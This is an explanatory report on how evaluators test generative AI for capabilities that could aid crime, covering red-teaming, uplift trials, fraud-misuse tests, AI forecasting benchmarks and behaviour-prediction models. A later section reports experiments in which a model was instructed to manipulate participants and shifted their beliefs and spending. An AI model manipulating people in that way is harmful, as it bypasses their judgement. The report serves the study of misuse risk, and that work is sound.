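# Prediction, adaptability and multimodal processing as warning signs of harmful use of generative AI

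## What is being tested, and when a capability counts as a warning

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Its best-known form, the large language model, learns patterns from very large collections of text and writes an answer piece by piece, each piece continuing what came before. One model can draft a letter, write a computer program and summarise a medical article. That generality also makes it useful to people with criminal or violent aims, and governments and AI companies now test advanced models for abilities that might help such people.

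Three of these abilities are very broad. Predictive capability is skill at forecasting events, people's behaviour or the results of an action. Adaptability is skill at changing a plan when a step fails or the setting is unfamiliar. Multimodal processing means taking in or producing more than one kind of material, such as speech and pictures. Honest users want all three, and developers work hard to provide them. It is therefore difficult to decide when growth in one of them is an indicator, meaning something measurable whose change is a sign that a risk is rising.

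*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a survey from Google DeepMind, uses "AI system" to mean a trained model together with any later tuning and any input or output filters. The difference between model and system matters for misuse because a filter can keep the public from using an ability that the model still has. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters.

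An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, will do, or enables people to do. Some evaluations are open-ended. In directed evaluations, as Weidinger and colleagues describe them, evaluators choose a target, decide how to observe it, measure it, and judge the result against a standard of what is good enough. Each step requires a decision. For example, a team testing adaptability might measure how many tasks a model finishes after an interruption or how long it takes to recover, and the two measures could rank the same models differently. The standard may be a threshold, which is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act.

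### Kinds of evaluation

*AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts evaluations by what they are meant to find out. Some test whether a model can do something by examining only its outputs. Others test whether the model is useful to people by examining what happens when they use it.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, belong with the tests of outputs. CSET gives the examples of GPQA and WMDP, which evaluators use to gauge chatbots' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Because every model faces the same questions, evaluators can compare this year's model with last year's, as an indicator requires. But a rising score can mislead. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, point out that a model may have met the answers during its training, and that developers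 may tune it to the test. They add that real situations change as one acts in them, while a fixed list of questions does not. This makes adaptability hard to measure with a benchmark. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues more broadly that static benchmarks are a poor guide to the safety of products in use, although companies still rely on them when they release and advertise new models.

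Red-teaming is an organised attempt by experts to provoke failures. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the usual exercise in four steps: organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that developers can correct the fault and test later models. One success is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, since a more skilled or more patient team might have succeeded.

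The choice of testers therefore affects the findings. Goldstein and Sastry observe that a company's own staff know the system best but may know little about a particular crime, and that they have a reason to play down what they find if they believe the company wants to ship its product. Outside contractors bring other expertise and more independence, but they often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and nobody has established how far these would deter a tester from speaking up about a dangerous result.

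In a human trial, researchers give the same task to people who have the model and people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. The uplift is how much better people do with the model. Because staging a real attack would be unethical, the task is a harmless substitute or a plan on paper, and CSET stresses that such measures are proxies for the risk. Two trials of the same model are hard to compare because testers differ in expertise, mood and how well they work together.

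Most published testing does not include a human trial. According to *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, recent reviews show that most safety evaluations judge single responses to researcher-written prompts. A single response gives a model little chance to revise a plan or anticipate what the other party will do next. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that dangerous-capability tests aim to find out what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. An ability that would greatly help a lone amateur may add nothing for a well-staffed criminal group that already has it.

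### Where the search for warning signs comes from

In *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, a July 2024 briefing paper from the Alan Turing Institute in London, Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues set out to forecast the points at which generative AI could sharply increase the risk to society. They drew on published research and the views of people working in government, and looked at three domains: writing malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning. Earlier studies had concentrated on changes in the technology, but Janjeva and colleagues also considered how ready malicious actors are to adopt it and the social conditions around them.

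They looked for what they called inflection points, where a technical, legal or social change makes risk start to rise much faster than before. Simple arithmetic gives one reason to expect such points even when a technology improves steadily. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model completes each step with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰. At 70% per step the model succeeds in about 3% of its attempts, at 80% about 11%, and at 90% about 35%. A benchmark of single steps would show two equal gains, while success on the whole task rises by 8 percentage points and then by 24. The formula also assumes that one failed step ruins the attempt. A model that can notice a failure and try another way will do better than *p*¹⁰, which is one reason to watch adaptability in particular.

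CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, has summarised candidate warning signs in each domain. For malicious code, they include systems that write sophisticated malware without human direction or cooperate with one another to do so. For radicalisation, they include better social awareness and persuasiveness, and better retrieval of outside documents, which would let a model tailor its messages. For attack planning, CREST lists "contextual adaptability", links between general models and specialised AI tools, and automated targeting. It also mentions further pressures, such as a generation that depends on AI from childhood and models trained across many computers beyond central oversight. All of these are forecasts based on expert judgement. CREST attaches no measured value to any of them, so they suggest where evaluators might look but don't provide a threshold for raising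 an alarm.

The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, counts criminal misuse among the most serious emerging risks, along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, and autonomous systems. Its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists three rapidly advancing capabilities of concern. The first is multimodal generation, which makes impersonation more convincing. The second is advanced planning and reasoning, which, combined with web search, could help someone design and adapt a strategy. The third is AI agents, systems that take actions on their own and might sustain criminal activity at scale without a person in charge.

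Multimodal processing is on that list outright, and adaptability is there as part of planning. Prediction has no entry of its own, either there or among CREST's candidates. It does turn up in the Institute's work, at the very top of a marking scale. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, graded how much a model's answers add to a web search on six levels, and reserved the highest for analysis that anticipates future developments. (Anna Gausen is an author of the Turing Institute paper as well.)

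To study criminal misuse, the Institute's staff begin with risk modelling, in which they work with specialists in serious crime to identify the stages of an offence at which AI could make success more likely. They then test models against those stages, hold red-teaming exercises in which experts play the criminal, and analyse anonymised usage data for signs of misuse. One stated purpose of this research is to find out whether inflection points have been reached.

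Mai and colleagues applied this approach to fourteen language models, using 1,674 scripted conversations about romance scams, the impersonation of company chiefs, and identity theft. Law enforcement and policy experts had checked the scenarios. Each conversation had twelve successive prompts, two for each of six stages of the crime, for a total of 20,088 evaluations. In 88.5% of responses, the model refused or gave only generic information that a fraudster could not have used. Judged by the information they brought together, 67.5% of responses were refusals or no better than a basic search. Material ready for use appeared in 5.6% of responses overall, and in 22.5% of those from models altered to remove their safety training.

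Mai and colleagues conclude that current text models pose relatively little risk of this kind, and their results support this for the models they tested. Three features of the design limit the conclusion. Experts estimated what a web search would have found, instead of a group of people doing the searches. Another language model graded the answers, and on the usefulness of criminal material it agreed with human experts less closely than the experts agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The tests also covered only text, although convincing audio and video come first among the Institute's own concerns. Finally, the figures predate February 2026, and later models could exceed them.

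### From capability to harm

When someone treats a growing capability as a warning of harm, the inference passes through five premises, usually without their being spelled out.

1. The model has the capability.
2. A malicious person can draw it out of the model.
3. The capability removes something that was holding that person back.
4. Such people adopt the model.
5. More harm follows.

All five premises have to hold. The evidence for them differs greatly in kind and quality, and it is strongest for the first, that the model has the capability. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests, begun in November 2023, and records rapid gains. But the UK government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes these results as controlled tests and says they are not an assessment of real-world risk. A laboratory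 score therefore supports the first premise but not the other four.

Whether a malicious person can draw the capability out depends partly on the person and partly on safeguards (the training, filters and account checks meant to stop harmful use). Tests can overstate or understate what criminals can do. Professional testers are skilled at elicitation, which means getting the best out of a model, and an ordinary offender may never come close to their results. But the public has far more time than any test team and tries a wider variety of approaches. Goldstein and Sastry warn that a company that tests on a small scale may be falsely reassured and learn of a misuse only after release.

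Whether a capability counts as a warning also depends on what was stopping people before. Someone planning a crime may lack knowledge, money, materials, accomplices or nerve, and a language model supplies only some of these. In an earlier forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, the UK government expected generative AI to lower the barriers for less sophisticated offenders but judged that the need for physical supplies would still impede sophisticated attacks. A model that plans better does not provide missing materials, though even an unremarkable model may be enough for someone who was held back only by being unable to write fluently in a foreign language.

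Testing a model cannot measure whether people will adopt it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) therefore argue, in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, that capability scores alone are not enough to assess cybersecurity risk, and that an assessment must also cover how attackers take up new tools and how much damage they could do with them. According to the government forecast, criminals would adopt generative AI at about the same rate as everyone else. If that is right, evaluators should not assume that offenders will always be quick to use a new capability, since they also have habits and methods that already make them money.

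Even wide adoption does not necessarily increase harm. An offender may switch tools and commit the same number of offences in less time, or defenders may gain as much from the technology as attackers do. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article in the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds that generative AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and easier to scale, but that evidence that it significantly enhances operational capability remains limited. Limited evidence of an effect does not show that there is none, particularly when terrorists try to hide what they do.

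A model's capability can rise, and criminals can use it, without causing more harm. CREST notes that a model with better social awareness could help extremists win recruits and could equally help with marketing and fundraising. Suppose a new model is much better at predicting which appeal will move which donor. Honest charities use it to raise more money, and a swindler who runs a fake charity uses it to write better letters. But suppose also that the swindler's main obstacle is that banks check new charity accounts and close the fake ones within days, before much money has come in. Donors then lose no more than they did last year.

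If the banks then relax their checks while the model stays the same, losses rise by more than they would have with the old letters. The change in banking practice causes this inflection point. Someone watching only the model's scores would have seen capability rise a year earlier and missed the inflection point.

A capability is a strong warning sign when people who have the intent, the means and access to the model lack only that skill to cause harm. It is a weak warning when other obstacles would still stop them, and hardly a warning at all when they already had the skill from another source. To apply this test, an evaluator needs a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what currently prevents them. Without one, a rise in predictive skill or adaptability shows only that the model has become more useful in general.

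Even so, there is a reasonable case for acting on capability alone. Some harms are too severe to wait for evidence of adoption, and evaluators can test a model before its release, when the developer can still withhold it. The case is strongest for rare, catastrophic acts and much weaker for common frauds, because the authorities can observe losses from fraud as they occur and adjust, and because withholding a broadly useful ability would deprive many honest users of it.

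### Three layers of context

Weidinger and colleagues describe this gap between a capability and its consequences using three layers of evaluation, which differ in how much of a system's surroundings the evaluators take into account. At the capability layer, evaluators examine the AI system and its technical parts in isolation. At the human interaction layer, they study the people who use the system, what those people want from it and how it affects them. At the systemic impact layer, they study its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

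Their own example is misinformation. Capability tests can show how often a model produces false statements. Finding out whether anyone believes those statements requires studying readers, because belief depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether a label marks them as synthetic. Whether public trust in the news declines also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers and established media, whose influence no experiment with individual readers will capture.

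The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to test each component separately and add up the results. This worked when the parts interacted predictably, but it fails in systems where people and software interact freely. Weidinger and colleagues therefore call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". They do not rank or order the three layers, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. A single method may also cover two layers. For example, when red-teamers record how hard it was to get a harmful result, they learn both what the model can do and how much difficulty a malicious user would face.

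For malicious use, tests at the capability layer help show whether a model has an ability and, when evaluators test safeguards, part of whether people can draw it out. Studies of human interaction help show whether people can do this and whether the ability removes an obstacle for them. Adoption and the amount of harm mostly have to be studied at the level of the wider system.

CREST reports that 85.6% of evaluations address model capabilities, the layer furthest from harm, while 5.3% address human interaction and 9.1% systemic impact. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) found the same imbalance in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a review of more than 200 evaluations published between 2018 and mid-December 2023. Malicious use was among the least covered areas. Most evaluations tested only text, and the reviewers found only four for audio output and none for video.

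Rauh and colleagues give some practical reasons for the imbalance. AI researchers know automated benchmarks well and prefer them. Outsiders can send questions to a commercial model through its public interface but can seldom see its training data or filters. Companies add to the imbalance by publishing mostly capability results when they announce a new model.

These shares cover every sort of harm, including social bias and misinformation, so the split for criminal misuse alone may differ. They also give a small question set the same weight as an elaborate trial with hundreds of participants. Reviews that closed in 2023 don't include later programmes such as the AI Security Institute's analysis of usage data. The shares do show that, at the time of the reviews, published results mainly covered whether models had an ability and rarely covered the effects of its use.

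### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, approach the same gap from the investigator's side. Their PPOu framework examines one malicious use of one AI system at a time, in three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Investigators first have to choose which malicious uses to examine, by asking experts, studying past incidents or analysing where a target is vulnerable. The framework can reduce uncertainty only about the uses they choose.

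At the plausibility stage, investigators try to establish whether the system can do the thing even once. They rely mostly on red-teaming, sometimes with other AI models as additional testers. They need not attempt the dangerous task itself, because success at a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills may be enough to make the danger plausible. Investigators must judge how close is close enough. Goldstein and Sastry suggest using a safety margin, as in engineering, so that investigators already treat the misuse as plausible if a model falls slightly short but later tuning or better tools could plausibly make up the difference.

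The main difficulty at this stage is interpreting a negative result. Models are general, and developers cannot reliably foresee what they will be able to do, so a failure may reflect the testers' method rather than the model's limits. Slightly rewording an instruction or allowing retries has sometimes revealed abilities that earlier attempts missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem and doubt that investigators can entirely remove it.

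A system that can do something once may still be no use to a criminal. Performance means how well, reliably and cheaply it does the job, and above all whether it improves on the alternatives. If an ordinary web search yields the same instructions, the model has added little. Investigators measure performance with benchmarks, cost estimates and experiments with people. Goldstein and Sastry cite a field experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who sent letters to 7,132 state legislators in the United States, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices, handling the letters as part of their normal work, answered the machine-written ones only a few per cent less often, so someone could evidently have used the model to fake a wave of public opinion.

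Most malicious uses are hard to test directly. For example, to learn how a propaganda agency would use a new model, researchers would have to give the agency the model. Laboratory volunteers lack the motives and resources of the people they stand in for, and real offenders may also use versions of a model that have no safeguards. A performance result is therefore only an estimate of what a malicious actor could gain.

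Unlike the other two stages, observed use provides evidence of what people do in practice. Companies can monitor their own services, journalists and researchers can investigate from public sources, and organisations can collect cases in incident databases. Investigators want to know who used the system, for what, and how often. The answers can contradict expectations. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, US government analysts worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. That did not happen, but criminals did start using encryption to conceal what they were doing. The analysts were right that the technology was powerful but wrong about who would use it and how, and further testing of the encryption itself would not have corrected their mistake.

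Records of misuse are biased because they contain only detected cases. If skilled offenders are caught less often than clumsy ones, the records will make AI-assisted crime look clumsier than it is, and collecting more cases in the same way will not correct the bias. A low number of recorded cases is also weak evidence about how the next model will be misused, because people who had no use for an earlier system may start using a better one.

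Investigators need not complete one stage before starting the next. Red-teamers can go back and test a misuse that nobody had thought of until it turned up in the records, and a performance study may show that a model is good at one narrow part of a task, which then deserves closer probing. Timing, though, limits how much advance warning is possible. Plausibility tests can be run before a model's release, but they reveal the least about actual harm. Observed use is the most direct evidence of the three, and it becomes available only once the misuse has begun.

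## Predicting events and people's behaviour

Every large language model is trained to predict the next word in a passage. It gives each possible next word a probability, and training adjusts the model until the words that actually follow receive high probabilities. This teaches the model to continue text, which doesn't necessarily make it good at predicting events. A model that continues "Analysts expect the central bank to" with "raise" has learned how financial journalists write, but it may still be bad at predicting whether the bank will raise interest rates next month.

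Misuse might depend on a model's ability to predict events in the world rather than text. This ability consists of three skills, which researchers mostly test separately. The first is forecasting public events, such as an election result or the fall of a currency. The second is forecasting what a particular person or group will do. The third is foreseeing the results of one's own action, which means comparing what would happen if one acted with what would happen if one did not. A person planning a crime depends most on the third skill, because planning involves predicting that one step will bring about the next. Researchers have the best evidence about forecasts of public events, because everyone can see afterwards who was right.

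### How to score a forecast

After a single event, nobody can say whether a forecast of 70% was right or wrong. Most forecasting researchers therefore average over many questions, using a score that Glenn Brier published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose someone makes three forecasts:

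| Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% that a rail strike goes ahead | It does | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 70% that a minister resigns this month | She stays | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 20% that a river floods | It does not | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. The forecast about the minister accounts for about nine-tenths of the total, because squaring gives large errors much more weight. Someone who answers 50% to every question, expressing no view either way, always scores 0.25, so a long-run average above 0.25 is worse than that.

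If an event's true probability is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The second term is the unpredictability of the event, which skill cannot reduce. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and less than 0.05 for something that is 95% certain. Two equally good forecasters will therefore get different scores if one has easier questions, which matters a great deal when comparing people with machines.

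### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known comparison, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute still runs. Its questions are all about future events, so no model can have been trained on the answers.

A new round of 500 questions opens every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public statistics. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are "market questions", which come from websites where people bet on events or pool their forecasts. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. In the benchmark's open tournament, entrants may use any tools, and for each market question they see the website's forecast from about ten days earlier.

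Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, are the human standard. They beat the best model in the first published results and were still ahead in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% would score 0.25, and superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement on that score, compared with 60% for GPT-4.5. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast fell from second place to 22nd within a year. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that continued, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

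These scores are Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and newer models have answered entirely different ones. For market questions, the benchmark compares each forecaster's error with the error of the market price. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty statistically, using models that answered overlapping sets. New models are therefore compared with the superforecasters indirectly, through a chain of comparisons that gets longer over time.

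Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap was 0.017 by early 2026. They also describe how the leading entrants worked. xAI gave its Grok model search tools, had it make eight forecasts and averaged them. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, built a system that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If the result differs greatly from the market price, a model reviews it and may move it closer to that price. This review step alone improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01.

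In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system led the AI entries and was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In preliminary results on dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The statistical case for parity is that the data do not rule it out. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Noisy data can hide a real difference, so these results do not show that the AI systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute acknowledged that the margins of error overlap substantially and that its extrapolation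 from the 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters and sells their forecasts, disagreed publicly the same month. *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems which keep improving are being compared with a fixed human baseline from 2024. The superforecasters in that round also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. The company also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, concern matters that sports databases cover thoroughly, and have little in common with its clients' problems, where information is sparse and messy.

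In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment's chief, Warren Hatch, calls for a contest in which people and models answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest in the outcome, but the facts it cites are undisputed, and the Forecasting Research Institute had itself listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

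Good Judgment's other objection is that models may simply copy the market price. Bastani and colleagues had themselves found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw, and that it gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested how widely this objection applies, using 423,396 market forecasts with known outcomes. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of 527 entries will look good by luck.

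Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, came close to beating the price. Other people had singled out those two before the analysis, so their individual results deserve more weight than if Dominus had picked them from the list afterwards. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better, an entrant who copied the displayed price would score about 71, and one who copied the newer price from the day forecasts were due would score about 72. The superforecasters, who had also seen prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Copying therefore explains GPT-4.5's standing much better than it explains Cassi's.

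Another of Dominus's results is more informative about misuse. The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own plain models on the same questions with and without the market price. They score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while always answering 50% would score 50. Nearly all the plain models' apparent skill on these questions therefore came from people who had already thought about them. No public market exists for the questions in a criminal's plan, such as whether a particular bank will freeze a particular account. Systems that search for evidence, as Cassi's does, presumably depend less on the price, but the public data include no matched test of them without it.

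*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports similar findings for the top systems from a live comparison on a different website, the forecasting platform Metaculus. Ten of the platform's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question on its own scale, far too small a lead to distinguish from chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The human forecasts in this comparison are new, which answers the complaint about a frozen standard, though Hatch insists that Metaculus professionals are not superforecasters. The recent results have persuaded, among others, the forecasting writer de Neufville (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), who had argued a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people and who now works with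 an AI forecasting company.

The best AI systems are roughly level with very good human forecasters on public yes-or-no questions. Whether they are slightly better or worse matters much less for crime than for the business of selling forecasts, because few offenders could ever have consulted a panel of superforecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that hiring such a panel costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI provides comparable forecasts cheaply and immediately. It therefore widens access to good forecasts, and would have done so even if it had remained slightly less accurate than the best human forecasters.

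### When a trend breaks

Scores on yes-or-no questions also don't show how far off a forecaster was. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that prices will rise, and prices fall, the Brier score is the same whether the forecaster expected a 10% rise or a thousandfold one.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) asks models to predict amounts as well as answer yes-or-no questions. It uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, collect taxes and fight wars. The researchers freeze a game at turn 60, give the model a written report of the state of the world, and ask about later turns. They then let the game continue and score the answers. On yes-or-no questions, where lower scores are better, nine models averaged 0.205 when predicting 30 turns ahead. At 210 turns ahead they averaged 0.264, which is worse than answering 50% every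 time. The models date from around 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger, from the same research group, found that more capable models tended to forecast amounts in games better at short range but worse at long range. The models stated a range for each quantity, including a high value that they thought the outcome had only a 10% chance of exceeding. The score for each range was in effect the sum of the Brier scores at every possible cut-off. Across 28 models, the correlation between the rankings by general capability and by forecasting score was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the more capable models looked better even at long range.

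To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew at an accelerating rate until a public-health measure brought them down. More capable models did worse here as well (a correlation of −0.62), but they did better in a control series with steady growth and a similar crash (+0.61). A capable model detects the acceleration and raises its high estimates to follow it, so when the trend suddenly breaks, those estimates end up far above the true values. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the 2008 crisis, hyperinflation, and measles from 1928 to 1962. The measles result is harder to dismiss because they had not selected those seasons for dramatic breaks.

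When asked directly, models correctly identified the hyperinflation episodes in 46 of 48 checks, so ignorance was not the main problem. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it disregarded that possibility and produced central estimates about seven million times too high. However, telling models that they were looking at COVID-19 data reversed the pattern, so the weakness varies between cases.

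Many criminal schemes follow this pattern. A successful fraud may grow quickly until a bank or the police notice, then stop abruptly. A model that extrapolates the growth and underestimates the risk of interruption would give a swindler bad advice about when to quit. No one has tested this directly, and the most capable models of late 2026 are newer than those in the study. Still, the results suggest caution about treating a good score on yes-or-no questions as evidence of general foresight.

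### What a person or a group will do

Forecasting people's behaviour requires different data from forecasting events, and researchers have begun to train models for this purpose. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained an early example, Centaur, on volunteers' trial-by-trial choices in psychology experiments. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) extends the approach with a model called Chiron, which also learns from questionnaires, personal essays and social media posts. Chiron's training and test data include more than 288,000 records of individual people and the results of 78 social science experiments.

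Ye and colleagues trained one model to do three things. It estimates psychological traits from what someone has written or answered. It predicts answers that the researchers have held back, such as how justifiable a person considers cheating on taxes, given that person's views on family and work. It also simulates groups of respondents, and its training rewards it for reproducing the spread of human answers as well as their average. General-purpose models simulate groups poorly because they make the simulated people too alike and so exaggerate how strongly an experiment affects them.

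Chiron's predictions about individuals were right about 50% of the time on average across 29 kinds of behaviour, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general models. Groups were easier to predict, as one would expect, because individual quirks largely cancel out. In studies that Chiron had not seen in training, it correctly predicted the direction of about 90% of the differences between experimental conditions, and its errors in estimating the size of those differences were at least 82% smaller than those of general models.

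Because of this contrast, prediction might help a fraudster who sends the same appeal to a hundred thousand people more than an offender whose plan depends on what one security guard does on one evening. The fraudster needs to know only how people respond on average, while the other offender needs a forecast about an individual, and those are still poor. The people in Ye and colleagues' data had also supplied a lot of information about themselves, which an offender may not have about a stranger.

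A forecast about a person is more dangerous to rely on when it comes without a reliable estimate of its uncertainty. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) examines such estimates using the website of RTL, the main news broadcaster in Luxembourg, where readers can like or dislike each other's comments. A model was given between 3 and 72 of a reader's earlier reactions and had to predict the next one by writing "1" for a like or "0" for a dislike. Its next-word prediction was therefore also a forecast of behaviour, which could be checked for accuracy. The study used the probability that the model gave to each digit as the measure of its confidence.

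Two small open-weight models predicted readers' likes poorly. The larger was right 53.6% of the time, while a simple rule based on each reader's past share of likes was right 59% of the time. The larger model's average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so its confidence barely helped to identify mistakes. Its Brier score was 0.294, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving a probability of 50%. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but also more overconfident.

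Models can make such predictions. After Schwager and colleagues trained the larger model further on the reactions of 3,247 other readers, its accuracy rose to 75.8% and its confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. A light commercial model from Google reached 68.7% without any special training. The obstacle was largely a lack of suitable data, which a platform has in abundance and an outsider would have to obtain. However, a like or dislike is a small act with two possible outcomes and nothing at stake, so predicting one is very different from predicting whether someone will report a suspicious message.

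### Influencing people

Anticipating how a listener will react can help a speaker choose what to say. However, the evidence that models can change minds is stronger than the evidence that they can forecast what individuals will do, which suggests that persuasion may need less prediction than one would expect.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers evidence that the listener can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses the listener's judgement, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

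Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 and then talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model's hidden aim was to persuade them of one side. In one condition, it was instructed to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, it had a similar aim but no such instruction, and was told not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what effect the conversation had beyond that of slanted information. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and decided whether to commit in principle to an action and whether to back it with money.

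The model could manipulate when instructed to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. The effects differed between topics and countries, so a result about health advice in Britain is weak evidence about investment advice in India. The number of manipulative techniques in a conversation did not consistently predict whether it changed the participant's mind. Although evaluators can easily count such techniques in a model's output, the count is therefore a poor substitute for studying the effects on people.

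Akbulut and colleagues describe conflicting research on how much this success depends on anticipating the individual. One study found that messages a model had tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 found only a small benefit from personal tailoring and a much larger one from filling a message with facts. If the second result holds generally, a model can be very persuasive without being good at predicting a particular person, and improvement in one ability should not be treated as a sign of improvement in the other.

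Akbulut and colleagues also cite studies in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and than human persuaders with an incentive to succeed. Offenders could seldom recruit people that persuasive. But participants in such experiments don't have to trust a criminal, so the results may not apply to fraud or radicalisation, where the persuader has to win that trust.

### Foreseeing the results of one's own action

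A forecaster can be excellent at predicting events and still give misleading advice about what to do. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, published by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example. A FutureSearch employee asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than a billion dollars of damage if the United States legislated a pause in training advanced models before the end of 2026, and how likely if it did not. The answers were about 62% and 8%. The model estimated that a pause had only a 1.5% chance of happening, and reasoned that if one did happen, some shock had probably forced it and could also bring the damage. Someone who saw only the two answers could wrongly conclude that a pause would itself make the damage about eight times as likely.

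The model's answer is P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* in cases where *X* turns out to be true. A person deciding whether to act needs P(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* if someone brings *X* about and changes nothing else. Researchers can seldom check this second kind of forecast, because they can only observe what happens either with the action or without it.

Freeciv avoids the problem because Lee and colleagues can copy a saved game, change one thing and let the copy run, so that each branch has its own true outcome. In two small trials, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models made gains on these questions, averaging between 0.013 and 0.062. Lee and colleagues call the trials demonstrations, too small to establish how good the models are.

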